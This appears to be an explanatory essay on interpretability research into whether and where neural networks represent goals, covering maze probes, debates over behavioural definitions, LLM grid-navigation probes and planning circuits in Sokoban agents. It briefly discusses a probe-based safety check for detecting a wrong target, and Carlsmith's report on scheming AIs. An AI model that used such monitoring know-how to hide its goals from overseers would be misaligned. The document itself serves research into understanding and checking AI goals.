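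The post also describes a failed search for a network's objective. A small network was trained on one reward until it seemed to have learned its environment well, and then on a different reward. If the second round had mostly changed the network's objective, the difference in weights would have shown where the objective was. But the second round also changed how the network chose its actions. Subtracting the change from the earlier network was meant to produce one that avoided the second reward, but even after some retraining it showed no sign of this. Reversing a change in the weights need not reverse its effect. If a preference depends on w² and training raises w from 0 to 1, subtracting the change from the original 0 gives w = −1, where the preference is as strong as at w = 1.

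The author later regretted not first asking what an objective is. A network might store an objective explicitly, store only a pointer to something in its environment, or have a collection of habits and no explicit objective.

### Looking for an objective in a maze

A 2023 project defined an agent's objective as the criterion its internal action-selection mechanism uses to assess which actions will bring about the target outcome. In a chess program that searches through possible games, this criterion is the function that evaluates positions, and in a thermostat it is the stored ideal temperature.

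By this definition, an objective must contain information about the target, because otherwise the mechanism couldn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. The mechanism must also use that information. In a complicated environment, the information will probably have to include facts about the present situation, such as where the target is.

The researchers looked for this information in networks that steer a mouse through mazes. One network had learned to reach a piece of cheese, another had learned to go to the top-right corner, and a third had random weights. The researchers used probes to try to read the position of the cheese from the activations. As they had predicted, the probes did better in the middle and later layers of the cheese network than in the same layers of the other two.

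They then added a red gem to the cheese network's mazes. In the later layers, the probes located the cheese and the mouse fairly well, but the gem about as poorly as in the untrained network. The researchers suggested a simple safety check based on this result. If probes can locate the gem more accurately than the cheese, the network is probably pursuing the wrong target and should be shut down.

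This check is flawed because the mouse's position also scored well, even though it isn't the network's goal. The network needs the positions of both the mouse and the cheese to choose a route. The researchers had no way to locate the action-selection mechanism and could only guess that it lay in the middle or later layers, so they couldn't distinguish an objective from other information that the mechanism uses. The check would also give the same result for a network that was avoiding the cheese, and it couldn't detect the goal of reaching the top-right corner, because all the networks kept track of that corner.

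The researchers first described probe scores as a stand-in for mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce our uncertainty about the position of the cheese. A reader pointed out that this was wrong. If X is the position of the cheese, then

I(X; activations) ≤ I(X; input)

because a network can't add information about the maze that wasn't in the picture of it. A probe's score *can* rise from one layer to the next. For example, suppose the input is two random bits and we want to know whether they differ. The input settles the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but the best linear probe on the input is right only 75% of the time. If the next layer has a neuron that computes the answer, a linear probe on that layer is always right, although the mutual information is still 1 bit.

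A probe's score therefore reflects how easily that kind of probe can use the information. With this correction, the maze experiments show that the trained network kept the position of the cheese easy to read, but not that of the gem. They don't show that the network used what the probes read. Other researchers had provided some evidence of that when they changed where the mouse went by adding vectors to a similar network's activations.

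### Is goal-directedness a matter of behaviour?

Some people think it is a mistake to define goals by what is inside a system. One argument for this view concerns goal-directedness, the degree to which a system pursues a goal:

- We want to know how goal-directed a system is so that we can predict other properties, such as how safe and how useful it is.
- Those properties depend only on the system's behaviour.
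- If goal-directedness also depended on internal structure, two systems that always behaved alike could be equally safe and useful but differ in how goal-directed they were, so it would be a poor predictor.
- So we should define goal-directedness by behaviour alone.

"Behaviour" here means everything the system would do in every possible environment. On this view, an enormous lookup table is as goal-directed as a thinking person if the two would always act alike. The argument follows Dennett, who held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires really has them. Internal structure is still useful because it can help us work out what a system would do.

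The third premise drew the most criticism. One critic compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether they will hit us, but two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, perhaps because one is tired. A property can therefore help predict an outcome without matching it exactly. The argument's author accepted that this probably defeats the argument, but still thought that two systems with identical behaviour should count as equally goal-directed.

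Another critic objected that goal-directedness is a cause of behaviour, so it shouldn't be defined by behaviour. Whether a car stops in time depends only on how it moves, but we don't define working brakes by the car's movement, because they help produce it.

In practice, we also never have a system's complete behaviour. A table of responses to every text of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries. We can only watch a system in some situations and try to predict what it will do in others, and its internal structure is often the best guide. For instance, the Go program AlphaGo uses a network to evaluate positions and also searches through possible continuations. The network plays well without search too, so it might be hard to tell from a few games whether the program was searching. Knowing whether it searches would help us predict its moves in unfamiliar positions.

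Suppose two agents move along a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 10. The first stores the number 8, compares it with its own position, and moves towards it. The second has a separate rule for each position, so that it goes right at positions 0 to 7, stops at 8, and goes left at 9 and 10. The agents behave identically in this corridor. If we extend the corridor to 20 and put them both at 15, the first moves back to 8 but the second has no rule to follow.

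*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* would call both agents behaviourally goal-directed, but only the first mechanistically goal-directed. An agent is mechanistically goal-directed, roughly, if we can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues it. The post conjectures that agents which reliably achieve complicated goals in varied environments will usually be goal-directed in both senses, since a collection of rules would fail too often. A commenter replied that different mechanisms which behave alike in training and testing rarely do so in every situation. The two agents, for example, behave alike only until we lengthen the corridor.

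By this point the dispute was mostly about the word "define". *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, a follow-up to the original argument by the same author, rejects the label "behaviourist" and says that examining a system's structure is probably the only tractable way to check whether it is goal-directed. The post still recommends first working out which behaviours worry us, which is reasonable because even a structural definition has to pick out systems that behave in certain ways. But a behavioural definition can't replace the working definition of structure. Even if we agree that both agents in the short corridor pursue position 8, we can ask whether some part of each agent has the function of specifying that position.

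### Problems for both kinds of definition

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises both approaches. Its main behavioural target is a definition on which a decision is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming it is the best way to achieve the goal. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is doing as well as possible. The mouse provably scores 0 under the definition, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get there.

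We can handle some of these cases by separating what a system can do from what it tries to do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's abilities from subtasks, then measures how fully the model uses them on a larger task. A model that can measure blocks accurately but takes only one careless measurement would get a low score. A model with poor abilities could still get a high score if it makes full use of them.

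It is harder to determine how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. We can test these possibilities by offering it other food, but however many tests we run, some more specific goal will still fit the results. The problem is harder still when other agents are involved. If two mice are competing for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

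Rajcic and Søgaard raise two conceptual objections to looking for goals inside a system. First, different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe trained on some examples may not recognise others. Second, a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might reliably find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese.

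They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of probe did better than chance. The researchers conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose each network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both multiply it by −6. No linear probe can separate the two kinds from the raw weights, but we could tell them apart by running each network once. A non-linear probe could learn the rule in this case, but finding it in a larger network from 1,000 examples may be difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of probe could explain the result. The experiment shows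 that goals are hard to find in raw weights, which is a good reason to study what the weights compute.

Their broader conclusion is that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model we have chosen for it. They recommend studying how agents behave in realistic simulations instead. But every causal-role function depends on which ability we choose to explain, and claims about the function can still be wrong once we have chosen. For example, if we ask how the first corridor agent finds position 8, it is true that the stored number helps and that changing it changes where the agent stops.

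### Comparing an agent's actions with its own map

Behaviour can also mislead us about an agent's goals when the agent has false beliefs. Someone who walks the wrong way to the station may be trying hard to get there with a bad map. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this by reading a language model's map from its activations.

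Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to move through grids towards a goal square. The model could see the whole grid, written as text. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes interfered with the goal in the prompt.

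They then trained a non-linear probe to predict what was in each grid cell from activations just before the model began to reason. The probe got about 70% of cells right, while linear probes never exceeded 40%. The resulting map was blurred, with several cells near the true goal labelled as the goal. To compare the map with the model's behaviour, they took the most likely positions of the model and the goal, worked out the best moves on that map, and checked whether the model had made those moves.

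On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. In open space, two of the four directions are often equally good, so a map with random errors of the same size would also make some of the model's mistakes count as optimal. The real grid, on which about 87% of the model's moves were optimal, also predicted those moves slightly better than the decoded map did. The decoded map did better when it included several possible positions for the model and the goal, but including more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

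Another worry is that a non-linear probe might compute the map itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this about a well-known network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, whose activations revealed the state of the board. Researchers also edited that internal board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited one. When Arghal and colleagues patched single layers at the kind of token position where they had read the map, the model's choices didn't change. Patching changed the choices only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the one just before the answer. So the map they decoded is present in the network, but they haven't shown that the network uses it where they read it.

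In another test, a decoder had to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't build a plan by guessing one move and continuing from it. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using those from afterwards. With the earlier activations, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed only 0.1% of the time, though this is a low bar because routes often continue in the same direction. The activations contain some information about future moves, but this is far from enough to show that the model contains a planner.

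### Goals that are not in one place

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two ways a system could be goal-directed. In the clean case, the system has a "goal slot" and a goal-pursuing engine, which includes its knowledge of the world and its ability to reason about means and ends. Changing the goal in the slot redirects the whole engine. In the messy case, the system's goal-directedness comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by different situations, and it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are beliefs or abilities.

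He thinks this is a matter of degree, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do a task they have never seen before, but they also take a cookie because they happen to walk past the jar. Values and abilities can be mixed too. He imagines an animal lover who takes a job on a factory farm to donate the wages to animal charities. However hard they try, compassion will probably keep them from working as efficiently as someone who enjoys the job.

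The stored 8 in the first corridor agent is clearly a structure whose function is to specify the destination, because if we change it to 3, the agent goes to 3 just as competently. To send the second agent to 3, we would have to change six of its eleven rules.

Under the working definition, each of the second agent's eleven rules is a small structure. The eleven rules together are also a structure, whose function is to bring the agent to position 8. No part of the agent specifies position 8, so this larger structure pursues a goal that no structure in the agent represents.

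The claim that a network contains a structure that pursues goal X is harder to make informative when the network is large. The whole network produces all of its behaviour, so if we call the whole network that structure, we may only be describing its behaviour again. The claim is more informative if the structure excludes some of the network, and we can remove the rest without much effect on the pursuit of X. It is also more informative if we can use it to predict how the network's heuristics will change together. If intervening on a pattern shared by many heuristics makes them all favour a new outcome, something inside the network coordinates them, even if it has no single location. If we can only redirect them one at a time, "the goal" is a quotient, a summary that groups different rules by the outcome they lead to. Such a summary can be accurate and useful, but we shouldn't expect to find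 a part of the network that corresponds to it.

The difference matters for safety because it affects how hard it would be to replace a dangerous goal. In a clean system, an engineer who found the goal slot might be able to change only that, whereas in a messy one they might have to change a large part of the system. Carlsmith makes a similar point about training, that it would be harder to redirect a messy system with a small adjustment.

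### Plans in a Sokoban network

The best evidence that a top-down search can succeed comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and error, with no built-in method for predicting the results of their moves. They are recurrent, and their activations form grids, called channels, that match the squares of the board.

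Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, started with a definition of planning. An agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that a network that plans in Sokoban would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it.

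Linear probes could decode both from the activations at the square, and did much better than probes given only the board. When decoded across the whole board, these directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move, and sometimes the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

To test whether the represented routes affected the player's behavior, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the activations so that the network represented the long route instead. Changes to the last layer made the player take the longer path to the boxes in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. They made the player push a box along the longer path in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1%. This is much stronger evidence than the maze probes provided,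 because the researchers specified in advance what each change should do and then observed it.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied another network with the same architecture and found that its plans could be read without a probe. Some channels correspond to a direction, so if the "right" channel is active at a square, a box there will go right. Interventions on the channels for the player's movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for interventions using probes. The probes had apparently also picked up channels that only correlated with the plan.

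The weights show how the network makes a plan. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 5. In a simplified version, the network first activates "right" at squares 1 and 4. One set of weights then extends the route forward from 1 to 2, and another extends it backward from 4 to 3, which completes the plan. Walls produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along a blocked route, erasing the route. If two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

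The planner is partly isolated. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored values of the 59 channels that hold routes and let the network recompute them from the current board, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 route channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. Understanding the planner also let them get the network, trained on 10×10 boards, to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4.

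Sokoban networks are unusually easy to study because their activations have the same layout as the board, whereas a language model has no such layout. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether generic agents learn to plan in generic environments. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed only one network in detail, but they found the same main components in four others.

They present their network as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. The evidence for internal search is strong, but the evidence for an internal goal is more mixed and shows how clean and messy goal-directedness can occur in the same network. Some channels mark where the targets are, much as the maze network represented the cheese's location. But the activations that represent routes don't get weaker as a route gets longer, even though the training reward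 included a penalty of 0.1 for each step.

The network usually takes the shorter route because the route-extending weights add only a few squares at a time, so a short route normally connects a box to its target before a long one. This preference comes from how the planner works, and the network has no stored penalty on long routes. The same weights therefore have two functions, building routes and favouring short ones. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this account by using it to make the network choose the longer of two routes.
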